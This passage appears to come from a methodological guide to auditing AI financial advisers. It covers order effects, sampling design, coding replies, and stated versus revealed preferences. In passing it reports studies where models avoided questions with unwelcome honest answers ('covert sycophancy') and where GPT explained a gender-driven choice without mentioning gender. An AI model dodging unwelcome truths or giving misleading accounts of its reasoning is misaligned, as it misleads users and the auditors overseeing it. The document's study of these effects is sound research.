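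Order effects that look small in the total can still be large for individual questions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) drew a new order of five answers for each run. In nearly 30,000 runs on escalation, Claude chose the answer in first position 22.1 per cent of the time, a small but statistically clear departure from the expected 20 per cent. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) found that using a single order would have misstated the model's overall abstention rate by only 0.21 percentage points, yet on 7.8 per cent of the questions the model switched between answering and abstaining purely because of the order. Order effects may therefore distort the entries for single scenarios in a decision vector even if they barely change the overall choice share.

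The order matters most when the adviser is undecided. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) tested ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families on twenty moral dilemmas, in 1.35 million trials. The effects of presentation were largest where a model was close to indifferent between two actions, and vanished where it clearly favoured one. An auditor who tests for a tilt with two funds of roughly equal merit is therefore using the scenarios in which the order can distort the result most. A low flip rate may also mean only that the questions were easy. Longer lists add to the problem because the model is uncertain more often. In *Consider, Then Choose* (2026), the share of questions on which the model was uncertain rose from 7 to 24 per cent as the number of options rose from 2 to 20.

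Policy questions can be close calls too. Nikolaev (2026), in *Are LLMs ready for HARDCHOICES?*, asked models about issues that divide people within the same political camp, such as whether to legalise sex work or keep nuclear power stations running. The models answered on a five-point scale between two opposing stances, so they could express indifference but not support both. Neither stance belongs naturally at the "1" end, so a model with a settled view should mirror its rating when the ends are swapped, turning a 2 into a 4.

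Nikolaev found that both large and small models were often incoherent but rarely declared themselves neutral. A survey that asked each question only once would therefore have recorded many unstable answers as political opinions. When the models did take a stance, they agreed with one another to a remarkable degree. That agreement could indicate a shared leaning if the stances hold in both orders.

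### Labels, and the trouble with yes and no

The first option is usually also labeled A. As long as the labels stay in alphabetical order, swapping the options balances position and label together, which is enough for an auditor who only wants to measure the adviser's preference. To find out which of the two affects the choice, the auditor has to separate them, for instance by printing B above A.

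The evidence is mixed on whether models favour an answer because of its position or its label. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) numbered the answers in reverse while leaving them in place, and the models still favoured the early positions, so the numbers weren't the cause. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites earlier experiments in which the label mattered more than the position. It also reports that telling a model the order is random doesn't remove the bias. In an experiment it cites by Brucks and Toubia, GPT-4 chose the same slot up to 91.67 per cent of the time, and only averaging over all 32 versions of the prompt solved the problem.

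Averaging the two orders can also hide a failure. Mozo Quesada and colleagues asked models whether sentence 1 was more stereotypical than sentence 2, then swapped the sentences. In an extreme case, a model picked the stereotypical sentence with probability 1.00 in one order and 0.005 in the other. The average is about 0.5, which looks neutral, but the model was responding only to position. An auditor should therefore publish the result for each order alongside the average.

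Yes/no questions are harder to balance, because the word "yes" always goes with the affirmative answer. Huang asked each model whether it approved of a course of action and, separately, whether it opposed it, with "yes" printed first in half of the prompts and "no" first in the other half. A model with a consistent view should give opposite answers to the two questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning mostly answered "no" to both. Its bias was 0.91 on a scale where 1 is the largest possible effect, with 0.70 coming from the word itself and 0.21 from the order in which the options were printed.

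Other models passed this test but had a different bias. Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, and varied which label stood for approval. GPT-5.6-Luna then favoured whichever answer affirmed the question, with an effect of 0.42, compared with a bias of only 0.08 in the yes/no test. In the yes/no format, a bias towards the affirmative verdict and a bias against the word "yes" can offset each other. Extended reasoning helped unevenly. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, it nearly removed the effect of position but left the effect of the word. For advice, the simplest precaution is to ask "Which fund should she buy?" rather than "Should she buy the first fund?"

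Auditors also need to vary the wording and order of rating scales. *Do LLMs Give Consistent Opinions?* pairs each of 1,235 opinion questions with five rewordings of the answer scale and six orders of the answers.

### How many scenarios, wordings and repeats

An auditor who can afford 1,000 queries has to divide them among scenarios, wordings and repeats. Suppose the audit has S scenarios, each with K wordings of its own, and sends each wording R times. The variance of the average choice share is

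σ²_S / S + σ²_K / (SK) + σ²_R / (SKR).

Here σ_S is the standard deviation of the adviser's true choice share across scenarios, σ_K is that share's standard deviation across wordings of the same scenario, and σ²_R is the variance of a single reply with scenario and wording fixed. The standard error is the square root of the whole expression.

Take σ_S = 0.20, σ_K = 0.15 and σ²_R = 0.18. With ten scenarios, one wording per scenario and 100 repeats per wording, the three terms are 0.004, 0.00225 and 0.00018. They add up to 0.00643, which gives a standard error of 0.080. The table compares this with other ways of dividing the same 1,000 queries. Its last column gives the effective sample size, the number of independent queries that would give the same standard error.

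| Scenarios | Wordings of each | Repeats of each wording | Standard error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 100 | 0.080 | 38 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.066 | 55 |
| 100 | 1 | 10 | 0.028 | 301 |
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 0.025 | 402 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.016 | 1,000 |

In the first design, 1,000 queries provide only as much information as 38 independent ones, because replies to the same scenario resemble one another (clustering). Most of the repeats add little precision. Cutting them from 100 to 10 per scenario would save 900 queries and raise the standard error only from 0.080 to 0.090, while an infinite number would lower it only to 0.079. An auditor who ignored the clustering would calculate a standard error of 0.016, a fifth of the correct one, and might report a 4-point tilt that is well within the noise.

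A simple way to get the standard error right is to calculate the choice share for each scenario, take the standard deviation of those shares, and divide it by √S. Huang follows the same principle by resampling whole dilemmas to compute intervals. Despite the 1.35 million trials, each comparison has at most eighteen independent units.

The last row of the table has the smallest standard error, but with one reply per scenario the auditor can't tell why the replies vary. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) likewise notes that a benchmark study's noise floor can't be calculated from a single run. Repeating one fixed prompt measures only the sampling noise, as *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) explains. The auditor can estimate all three variances from a small pilot with a few wordings and repeats of each scenario, then put them into the formula before buying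 the remaining queries. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing brand recommendations, uses such a calculation to decide whether an audit needs more repeats or more models, and *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) extends it to prompt variants.

The formula assumes that the scenarios are a sample from a larger population of situations. If a regulator cares only about ten particular scenarios, the first term drops out, and the standard error of the first design falls from 0.080 to 0.049. The formula also assumes that wordings vary independently from scenario to scenario. If all the scenarios share one template, or one order of options, as in the Bond University investment audit, the effect of that template or order doesn't shrink as the auditor adds scenarios.

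### Turning free text into choices

Many advisers answer in prose, so the auditor has to assign each reply to an option. The simplest way is to use a set of rules. For the general-purpose models in their audit, Mozo Quesada and colleagues used a program to remove any intermediate reasoning and look for a standalone letter, then for the exact text of an option. For four models, between 0.1 and 3.2 per cent of the replies matched neither, and the researchers excluded them. Rules work well when the adviser follows a format, but in ordinary prose, a rule that searches for a fund's name would count "I would avoid the high-fee fund" as a recommendation to buy it.

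Human raters understand such sentences but are slow, so auditors increasingly use a second language model as a judge. Huang's results suggest that this can work very well when the judge only has to identify a decision the adviser has already stated. The advisers described in their own words what they would do, and two judges from different model families classified more than 23,000 replies, agreeing on 99.3 per cent of them. All 159 disagreements were about whether a reply committed to any option, not which option it chose. Reordering or relabelling the options given to the judge reversed none of the decisions.

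Replies that fit no option are rarely a random subset. *D2VBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday dilemmas, includes a manual check of 100 such replies. The model referred the decision to others, such as the police or the courts, in 62 per cent of them, and the rest were too general to act on. Dropping these replies would remove the most cautious advice from the results, so an auditor should count them as a separate outcome.

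Even a fairly accurate coder can bias the shares. Suppose it recognises 95 per cent of the recommendations for the high-fee fund but also misreads 10 per cent of those for the low-fee fund as favouring the high-fee one. If the true share is 54 per cent, the coded share will be

0.95 × 0.54 + 0.10 × 0.46 = 0.559.

These errors exaggerate the tilt by almost half and shrink the measured effects of attributes. A fee increase that truly lowers the share by 26 points would appear to lower it by only 22. Errors that differ between groups are worse, because they can create an apparent effect where none exists. If the coder misread 10 per cent of the low-fee recommendations to men but only 4 per cent of those to women, perhaps because the replies to women were more direct, an adviser that treated both alike would seem to recommend the high-fee fund almost 3 points more often to men than to women.

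Having the same judge code every reply ten times and taking a majority vote would do little to fix this, because the judge tends to repeat its mistakes. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) calculated that repeated ratings, however many, carried at most as much information as 1.04 to 3.13 independent ones, depending on the model and the task.

A better remedy is to have people label a random sample of replies without seeing the machine's codes. The sample shows how often the coder correctly recognises a high-fee recommendation (h) and how often it wrongly reports one (f). If q is the coded share, the corrected share is

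(q − f) / (h − f),

which in the example is (0.559 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10) = 0.54. The correction has its own uncertainty. With 300 hand-labelled replies, it would add a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, slightly more than the sampling error of 1,000 independent queries. An auditor who compares men with women also needs labelled replies from both groups, to check that the error rates are the same.

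### Testing whether a change of input matters

Sometimes an auditor only wants to know whether an edit to the prompt changed the replies at all. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) presents a test for this that doesn't require coding the replies. The auditor sends the original and edited prompts k times each. Another model converts each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the auditor calculates how similar pairs of embeddings are. The scores between pairs of original replies show how much the replies vary without an edit, and those between original and edited replies show whether the edit changed them further. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how much the two sets of scores differ.

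To find out whether that number is larger than chance would produce, a program pools all 2k replies, deals them at random into two groups of k, and recalculates the divergence. If the edit had no effect, the real grouping should look like any random one. After B such shuffles, of which c gave a divergence at least as large as the real one, the p-value is

(1 + c) / (1 + B).

If 20 of 999 shuffles gave a result at least as extreme as the observed one, the p-value would be 0.021. Shuffling requires no further queries to the adviser. The program shuffles the replies rather than the similarity scores because each reply contributes to many scores, which makes the scores correlated.

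Rauba and colleagues tried this on a medical question, adding an instruction such as "Act as a doctor" or "Act as a comedian". For GPT-4, the doctor instruction gave a divergence of 0.22, which was within the noise, while the comedian instruction gave 0.32, which exceeded it. A smaller model, Gemma-2-9B, shifted significantly for the doctor but not for the comedian. They tested eight roles on nine models. Among 72 tests at the 5 per cent level, three or four would look significant by chance, so they suggest dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests.

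The test measures changes in the whole text, so it doesn't quite suit an audit of choices. A change of tone might register as a shift even if the recommendation stayed the same, while replacing one fund's name with another in an otherwise identical reply might barely register. An auditor can shuffle the coded choices instead, and use the difference in choice share between the two prompts in place of the divergence. If the audit covers many scenarios, the program should shuffle within each scenario so that differences between scenarios don't affect the comparison.

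### Rewordings that change the facts

An adviser that changes its recommendation after a rewording may be right to do so. "Has a moderate risk tolerance" and "gets nervous when markets fall" could describe the same client, but the second phrase suggests more caution, so it would be reasonable to recommend a safer portfolio. The auditor would then mistake good advice for instability. *VAL-Bench* (2025) contains 115,000 pairs of prompts designed to draw out opposing stances on the same issue, and models were consistent in between about 10 and 80 per cent of cases. Some of the inconsistency may come from models answering each prompt in the way its wording suggested.

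Auditors have to check that paraphrases mean the same thing before using them. One way is to give each wording to people who haven't seen the original and ask them to state the client's risk tolerance, time horizon and goal. If their answers differ between two wordings, the auditors rewrite or drop one of them. Auditors must not use the adviser's choices in this check, since dropping every wording that changes the recommendation would remove the effect they want to measure.

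The auditor can also ask the adviser about the facts. *Can Weight-Space Programming Alter Learned Ethical Priorities?* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a community group can either keep a promise to run a workshop for four people or run a different one for seven. In separate queries, the tester asks which option the group should choose, which keeps the promise and which serves more people, presenting the options in both orders each time. The example involves testing a model before and after an edit to its internals, but the same questions would work for paraphrases. If a new wording changes the recommendation but not the factual answers, the adviser probably didn't change its recommendation because it misread those facts.

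Translations raise the same problem. Yin (2026), in *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, asked four models which of two answers followed an instruction better, using 419 cases with a known correct verdict. Translating the cases into Chinese, or into a mixture of Chinese and English, changed 10.7 to 14.4 per cent of the verdicts. Yin told the translating model to preserve every error, because a translation that repaired the weaker answer could change which answer was better. An automatic check for missing text and altered numbers flagged 19 cases, and without them the range was 9.1 to 13.8 per cent. The check can't detect subtle changes of meaning, so bad translations may still account for some of the remaining changed verdicts. All four models were most accurate in English.

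An audit should also include edits that ought to change the advice, because an adviser that gave everyone the same answer would pass every test of stability. In another experiment, Rauba and colleagues asked models for recommendations on heart disease and edited the patient's details. Some edits, such as a new name, should not have affected the recommendation, while others, such as a cholesterol level that put the patient in a different risk group, should have changed it. They compared how often each model's replies shifted after the two kinds of edits. The best model depended on the limit they set on false alarms, with Phi-3 ahead at 1 per cent and Mistral-7B at 5 per cent.

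## Do stated principles, forced choices and open advice agree?

Most of the audits described so far use forced choices, in which the adviser must pick one of the listed options. An auditor could also ask the adviser what principles it follows, or let it give advice in its own words, without a list of options. These methods can give quite different results for the same system. For example, an adviser might say that low fees matter most, recommend the high-fee fund in 54 per cent of forced choices, and suggest paying off debts when a saver asks what to do with €10,000.

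People's stated preferences (what they say they want) often differ from their revealed preferences (what their choices imply they want). Researchers now use both terms for language models, where a "preference" can simply mean a stable tendency to choose one thing over another.

### General principles and particular cases

In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) wrote 23 general questions on topics including moral dilemmas, risk, fairness and reciprocity. They asked each question in eleven wordings and took the share of answers that endorsed a principle as the model's stated preference. They then presented 124 scenarios, each with one option that followed the principle and one that didn't. If a model endorsed a principle in 9 of 11 wordings but followed it in only 5 of 10 scenarios, the deviation between the two shares would be |0.50 − 0.82| = 0.32.

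The average deviation was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Part of that is chance, because each general question had only five or six scenarios on average and absolute differences can't cancel out. A model that answered everything by tossing a coin would show an average deviation of about 0.2.

Gu and colleagues also calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how far two distributions differ. It averaged 0.697 for GPT and 0.424 for Gemini, and they concluded that context changes GPT's underlying principles more than Gemini's. That conclusion is too strong, because the measure depends heavily on how one-sided the stated answers were. With their formula, a drop from 100 to 70 per cent support scores about 0.63, while an equal drop from 80 to 50 per cent scores only 0.10.

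Some of the deviations are reasonable. GPT agreed that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and it chose to have a self-driving car swerve into one person to spare five pedestrians. When swerving would hit two people, it chose not to have the car swerve. The study counts this as a departure from the stated principle, but accepting one death to prevent five doesn't imply accepting two.

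A more worrying example involves dating. Asked to choose between two partners as "Peter", GPT picked the more attractive one, but as "Kate" it picked the one with the higher income. The two scenarios differed only in gender, yet GPT explained Kate's choice in terms of compatibility and never mentioned gender. An auditor who read only that explanation would not have learned that gender changed the choice.

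There is similar evidence from medicine. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models to diagnose patients and inferred from the diagnoses how heavily each model weighed a missed illness against a false alarm. They separately asked the models to report these weights. All the models struggled to describe the trade-off that best explained their own decisions.

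### Choices that the model has to carry out

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that the scenarios in *Alignment Revisited* don't reveal preferences, because a model that answers a question about an imaginary car faces no consequences and its answer is just another statement. In their own experiments, twenty models from ten providers had to perform the tasks they chose.

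In one experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. The researchers took 180 real questions from the website Quora, 20 in each of nine categories, and added 20 resembling what models write about when they are free to choose any subject. From the choices they calculated Elo ratings, which come from chess. If one item has a rating d points above another, a model should choose it with probability

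1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

The gap between a model's highest-ranked and lowest-ranked categories was typically more than 600 points, which corresponds to choosing the higher-ranked one 97 per cent of the time. Free-writing questions ranked highest for nearly every model. All twenty models tended to avoid requests for product or service recommendations and for ethical judgements.

The models also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. This feature lowered a question's score by about 310 points, so a model would choose it over an otherwise similar question only about 14 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy. Language models assigned the labels, and some other feature of these questions may explain the models' choices. The finding still matters for advice, because telling a saver that a favourite fund is a poor choice is this kind of answer.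 An adviser normally can't swap one customer's question for another's. It could avoid the unwelcome answer by hedging, but the experiment didn't test that.

In another experiment, the models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. They picked the shorter version more often for tedious work, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative work, such as writing metaphors. The difference was larger in more capable models. Asking a model in a survey whether it likes sorting words would be a poor substitute for this test, because the model could answer without having to do the task.

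It is less clear that performing a task gives a model a stake in the choice, as a payment does for a human volunteer. But an audit of advice doesn't require the model to have a stake, because when a saver asks which fund to buy, the recommendation is itself the behaviour the auditor wants to measure. The objection to hypothetical scenarios is therefore much stronger for "What would you do if you controlled a car?" than for "Which of these funds should she buy?"

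### Picking one option and pricing both

Even two practical questions about the same options can produce opposite rankings. Suppose one gamble offers a 90 per cent chance of €20 and another offers a 30 per cent chance of €60. Both are worth €18 on average. In the 1970s, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people often choose the safer gamble of such a pair but demand a higher price for the riskier one.

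In 2026, an experiment found the same reversal in Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It used 28 pairs of gambles and 25,920 queries. In separate conversations, each model chose between the two gambles, set a selling price for the first, and set one for the second. If c is the share of choices that favour the safer gamble and v is the probability that the safer gamble gets the higher price, the rate of disagreement is

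c(1 − v) + (1 − c)v.

In the main version of the experiment, this rate averaged 48.4 per cent with the models' reasoning at its lowest setting and 30.7 per cent at its highest.

Some of this disagreement could come from random answers. When c and v are both 0.5, the formula gives 50 per cent even though neither format favours either gamble. A stricter measure is |c − v|, the smallest disagreement that the two shares allow. It averaged 34.2 per cent at the lowest setting and 27.1 per cent at the highest, so most of the inconsistency was not random. At the highest setting, 25.4 of the 30.7 points came from choosing the safer gamble while pricing the riskier one higher. The two formats rarely disagreed when one gamble was plainly better, which suggests that the models could compare gambles well enough.

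One explanation, from research on humans, is that a choice draws attention to the chance of winning, while a price draws attention to the amount. The experiment can't show whether this happens in a language model. Either way, the reversal could matter to an investor who uses an adviser to screen start-ups. The adviser might favour a steady business when asked "Which of these two should we fund?" but put a higher value on a long shot when asked "What is each of them worth?" Neither question reveals the adviser's real ranking, if it has one, so the auditor has to use the question the investor will ask, or report the results of both.

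### Room for "it depends"

Gu and colleagues dropped a third model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from the comparison because it gave neutral answers to about 84 per cent of the general questions, even though it was required to pick one of two answers. Most models do choose when required to, but the auditor then can't tell whether a choice reflects a firm preference or indifference.

*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this affects the match between stated principles and choices. The study tested 24 models on 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy, justice and creativity. An earlier project had derived the values from the principles that Anthropic and OpenAI publish for their models.

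The stated preferences came from asking each model which of two values should take priority. The 1,200 questions covered every pair of values in both orders and in five wordings, and the values were ranked by how often the model chose each one. The revealed preferences came from the model's choices in 3,000 dilemmas with two possible actions, such as whether an AI system should report a lie or let it stand to save a life. Each action had a list of the values that supported it. Choosing an action counted as a win for its values and a loss for those behind the other action, and Elo ratings turned these results into a second ranking.

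The researchers compared the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a value's places in the two rankings and n is the number of values, here 16. Identical rankings give 1, exactly reversed ones −1, and unrelated ones a figure near 0. The researchers ran the comparison in three versions, allowing or forbidding the answers "equal" and "it depends".

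| Abstract questions | Dilemmas | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| forced choice | forced choice | varied widely between models; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| neutral answers allowed | forced choice | generally higher; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| neutral answers allowed | neutral answers allowed | near zero or negative for many models |

For Llama, a correlation of 0.2 means that a value's position typically differed by almost six places between the two rankings. At 0.7, it differed by three or four. With only 16 values, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be statistically significant, so 0.2 is compatible with no relationship. An auditor who used only the first version might have reported that Llama doesn't follow its stated principles. The second version, which used the same dilemmas, supports nearly the opposite conclusion.

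When models could give neutral answers to the abstract questions, they did so in 48 to 100 per cent of the comparisons, depending on the model. Allowing these answers improved predictions of the models' choices in the dilemmas because Mahajan and colleagues left them out of the ranking and used only the comparisons on which a model took a definite position.

The drop in the third version is harder to interpret. Many models gave neutral answers to most of the dilemmas, and one group of small Mistral models did so in nearly all of them. The researchers excluded these answers too. If a model is neutral in 95 per cent of 3,000 dilemmas, only 150 decisions remain to rank 16 values. A ranking based on so few decisions is noisy, and noise pulls a correlation towards zero even where the underlying agreement is good. The remaining dilemmas are also unlikely to be typical, because the model found one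 action clearly better in each. The near-zero correlations therefore don't prove that models act against their principles.

Forced choices are hard to read as settled preferences, because many of the decisions behind the forced rankings disappeared once the models had an alternative. But the choices can't have been pure noise, because random answers to the dilemmas would not have produced a correlation of 0.7 with Llama's stated ranking. A weak but consistent leaning would explain both. A model could answer "it depends" whenever possible and still lean the same way each time a prompt rules that answer out.

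Allowing models to abstain isn't a complete solution, because they can choose a convenient middle option every time. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) measured how altruistic models' choices are. Its pilot study offered a selfish option, an altruistic one and a balanced one, and every model chose the balanced one every time. Removing the balanced option separated the other two, but models then had to choose whether a friend with $100 should keep all of it or donate all of it, and most sensible advice lies in between.

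### The same share from two different advisers

Suppose two advisers each recommend the high-fee fund in 54 per cent of forced choices. The auditor then repeats the test but also lets them answer that either fund would do.

| | High-fee fund | Low-fee fund | Either | High-fee share when forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser A | 52% | 44% | 4% | 54% |
| Adviser B | 3% | 7% | 90% | 54% |

Adviser A recommends one of the two funds for almost every query, and it chooses the high-fee fund slightly more often than the low-fee fund. Adviser B rarely recommends either, but when it does, it favours the low-fee fund by more than two to one. Adviser B's 54 per cent comes almost entirely from queries for which it would otherwise have recommended neither.

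Let h be the share of replies that recommend the high-fee fund and u the share that abstain. If an adviser keeps its definite recommendations when it can no longer abstain, its forced share must lie between h and h + u. That range is 52 to 56 per cent for Adviser A and 3 to 93 per cent for Adviser B, so a slight change of wording or order could move Adviser B's forced share to almost any value. An auditor who publishes only the 54 per cent hides this difference.

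For savers who insist on an answer, though, the two advisers are equally bad in the test, whether the tilt comes from a firm preference or a lopsided way of breaking ties. The abstention rate is useful for predicting how the advisers will answer when the question changes, and for deciding what to fix, since Adviser B might need only a better way of breaking ties.

### The case against forced choices

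The best-known criticism of forced choices is *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024). It examined the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire that researchers often used to locate language models on the political spectrum. The test has 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people", and four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Ten of the twelve earlier studies the paper reviewed had used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the four.

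When Röttger and colleagues left out such instructions, every model they tested often failed to choose. Three of the four GPT models never chose, and the most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, chose for only 76 per cent of the statements. The researchers read 100 of the non-answers and found that 6 were refusals and 63 argued for both sides. They concluded that if a model picks a side only under pressure, its choice is weak evidence of its values.

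The kind of pressure also mattered. Llama 2 models mostly complied with a plain instruction to choose, but no longer did so when the prompt added that the user would otherwise lose their job. GPT-4 gave few or no valid answers under any of the instructions. So two researchers who both "forced" a choice could have measured different things.

The researchers then had GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B respond to each statement in prose, for example by writing a blog post. GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 of the 62 statements, and Mistral on 23. Neither model switched in the other direction on any statement. Abstention can't explain this, because the prompts for prose also demanded a clear stance. Because the switches all went the same way, they look more like a general habit, either of agreeing with statements in a questionnaire or of disagreeing with them in an essay,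 than like separate changes of opinion.

Open-ended answers were at most slightly more consistent than forced choices. GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 13 statements and Mistral on 10 when the prompt asked for different formats, such as a blog post or an opinion piece. Röttger and colleagues therefore didn't claim that open-ended answers show a model's true opinions. They recommended testing models in the way people are likely to use them and limiting claims to the setting tested.

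Later research has not settled how forced choices distort the results. *GYROval* reviews studies of cultural and political values with conflicting findings. In one, the models' choices became closer to random after the researchers corrected for the order and labels of the options. Another found stronger cultural patterns when models could answer freely, and a third found fairly consistent results across the two formats.

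The usual defence of forced choices is practical. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) concedes that the Political Compass Test doesn't capture open-ended reasoning, but argues that fixed answers allow consistent comparisons on a large scale. They do, but consistency alone doesn't make a measurement relevant. A stronger defence is that many people who ask for advice need a single answer. A voter has one vote, a travel assistant with permission to book has to pick one hotel, and some managers in the Resume Builder survey let AI make final decisions about their staff. In these cases a forced choice matches real use, which is what Röttger and colleagues asked for. It is a poor match when a good adviser would ask a question first or advise buying neither fund.

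Models have also become more willing to choose, at least on some subjects. The three newer models in the Bond University investment audit always named a portfolio, as instructed, but this does not show how often they would have called two portfolios equally suitable.

### Advice without a list of options

When the user gives no list of options, the adviser decides which ones the user hears about. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, studied this with 100 requests for a top-five list, such as the best fields to study or the most promising sectors for a start-up. None mentioned AI. They sent the requests to four proprietary models (GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast) and thirteen open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They recorded how often AI appeared in the list and its average rank when it did.

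| Topic | Proprietary: AI in top five | Average rank | Open-weight: AI in top five | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 99% | 1.02 | 96% | 1.51 |
| Start-ups | 100% | 1.00 | 93% | 1.47 |
| Work | 84% | 1.31 | 60% | 2.13 |
| Investment | 70% | 1.54 | 52% | 2.06 |

The four proprietary models put AI first in every one of their lists for start-ups. The figures for investment may be lower partly because two of the five basic investment questions asked about asset classes and portfolio strategies, to which AI is not a natural answer.

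A forced choice between given start-ups would not have shown this pattern, because the auditor would have decided in advance whether an AI company was on the list. But without a fixed list, there is no obvious neutral share of AI recommendations to compare the results with. AI may have been the most promising sector for a start-up in late 2025, and if so, a model that always recommended it was giving good advice. Trabelsi and colleagues reply that such near-certainty looks like a default rather than an assessment, and that experts were much more cautious about investing in AI. That is plausible, but near-certainty would also be right if the answer were obvious.

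Their second experiment is more convincing because it has a known right answer. They asked models to estimate the salaries of 2,000 jobs and compared the estimates with the wages in American work-visa records. They matched jobs with AI in the title to others in the same occupation, industry and area. The proprietary models overestimated salaries for the AI jobs by about 10 percentage points more than for the matched jobs, and the open-weight models by about 4 points more. If a proprietary model's estimate for an ordinary job was 5 per cent too high, its estimate for the matching AI job would be about 15 per cent too high. The wages are from the 2024 fiscal year, so faster pay growth for AI jobs since then might explain some of the gap.

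Inflated salary estimates could well push a student towards a degree in AI, but they don't prove that the recommendations were wrong. An auditor could use open advice to identify a suspected bias, then test whether the AI label causes it with a counterfactual pair. The adviser would have to choose between two start-ups with the same finances, customers and staff, only one of which describes its product as AI.

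### What each format can support

No format is best for every purpose. The auditor first has to decide what the audit should establish.

| Format | What it can support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stated principles | a claim about what the adviser tells users about itself | may not predict its recommendations |
| Forced choice | a claim about what users get when they demand one of these options | can't distinguish a preference from a tie |
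| Choice with abstention | a claim about which recommendations survive when the adviser may decline | may leave few definite choices |
| Open advice | a claim about which options users hear about | often has no neutral share for comparison |

A gap between the results of two formats can itself be a useful finding. If a company advertises that its adviser puts low fees first, but the adviser's forced choices show no such priority, customers ought to know. But the auditor can call the gap a contradiction only after showing that the questions concern the same trade-off, which the self-driving car example does not show.

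Auditors who use forced choices can repeat at least part of the audit with an option to abstain, and publish the abstention rate beside each choice share. For Adviser B, the report would give the forced share of 54 per cent, then the second run's results of 7 per cent for the low-fee fund, 3 per cent for the other fund and 90 per cent abstentions. Reporting only that the adviser favours the low-fee fund in 70 per cent of its definite recommendations would be accurate but misleading, because only one reply in ten contained a definite recommendation.

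Auditors should count "equal" and "it depends" separately, because "equal" suggests that the adviser sees no important difference between the options, while "it depends" suggests that it lacks information. Auditors can check the second reading by supplying the missing facts. If an adviser answers "it depends on when she needs the money" and still says so after learning that the client needs it in fifteen years, it was probably avoiding a commitment.

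In some decisions, abstaining is a legitimate choice that carries its own penalty. Yamin and colleagues let models diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer the decision. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed illness and 0.5 for deferring. If p is the probability that the patient is ill, the expected penalty is 1 − p for diagnosing the illness and 4p for ruling it out. Deferring therefore has the lowest expected penalty when p is between 0.125 and 0.5. A model that defers in that range is weighing the penalties correctly, while one that defers at 0.9 is being too cautious. This difference would not show up in a test that required models to either diagnose the illness or rule it out.

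Abstention rates can also differ between groups of clients. An adviser might recommend the high-fee fund in 54 per cent of its definite replies to both men and women, but abstain for 10 per cent of the men and 40 per cent of the women. Comparing only the definite replies would suggest equal treatment, although the women would be four times as likely to get no recommendation.

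## How are choices turned into a measure of what the adviser weighs?

A choice share shows how often an adviser recommends the high-fee fund, but not how much a lower fee or a better return would change that share. To measure this, auditors fit a statistical model that gives each attribute a weight. They usually use the conditional logit, which the economist Daniel McFadden developed in the 1970s to analyse how people choose among a few options.

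### From values to probabilities

The model treats the adviser as if it gave each option j a total value

U_j = V_j + ε_j

and picked the option with the highest total. V_j is the systematic value, which depends on attributes such as the fee. ε_j is random noise, which changes from one query to the next, so the same scenario can lead to different recommendations.

The noise follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which the probability of a value below x is exp(−e^(−x)), and it is independent between options. Suppose option i's noise is x. Option i then beats option j if j's noise is below V_i − V_j + x. Multiplying the probabilities of beating each rival, and averaging over all possible values of x, gives

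P(i) = ∫ e^(−x) exp(−K e^(−x)) dx, where K = Σ_j exp(V_j − V_i)

and the sum includes option i itself. The substitution t = e^(−x) turns this into the integral of e^(−Kt) from zero to infinity, which is 1/K. Therefore

P(i) = exp(V_i) / Σ_j exp(V_j).

The odds of option i against option j are exp(V_i − V_j), so the logarithm of the odds is the difference in value. In an earlier example, raising a fund's fee from 0.2 to 1 per cent cut its share from 80 to 54 per cent. The odds fell from 4 to 1.17 and the log-odds from 1.39 to 0.16, so the increase lowered the fund's value by 1.23. If the same reduction applies elsewhere, the auditor can predict that the same fee increase would cut another fund's share from 30 to about 11 per cent.

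### Why a one-word answer fits the formula

For people, the Gumbel noise is a convenient guess. For a language model that answers with a single token (a word or a piece of one), it describes how the software works, as Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, prove. The model calculates a score u for every token in its vocabulary, confusingly also called a logit, and the software draws the answer with probability

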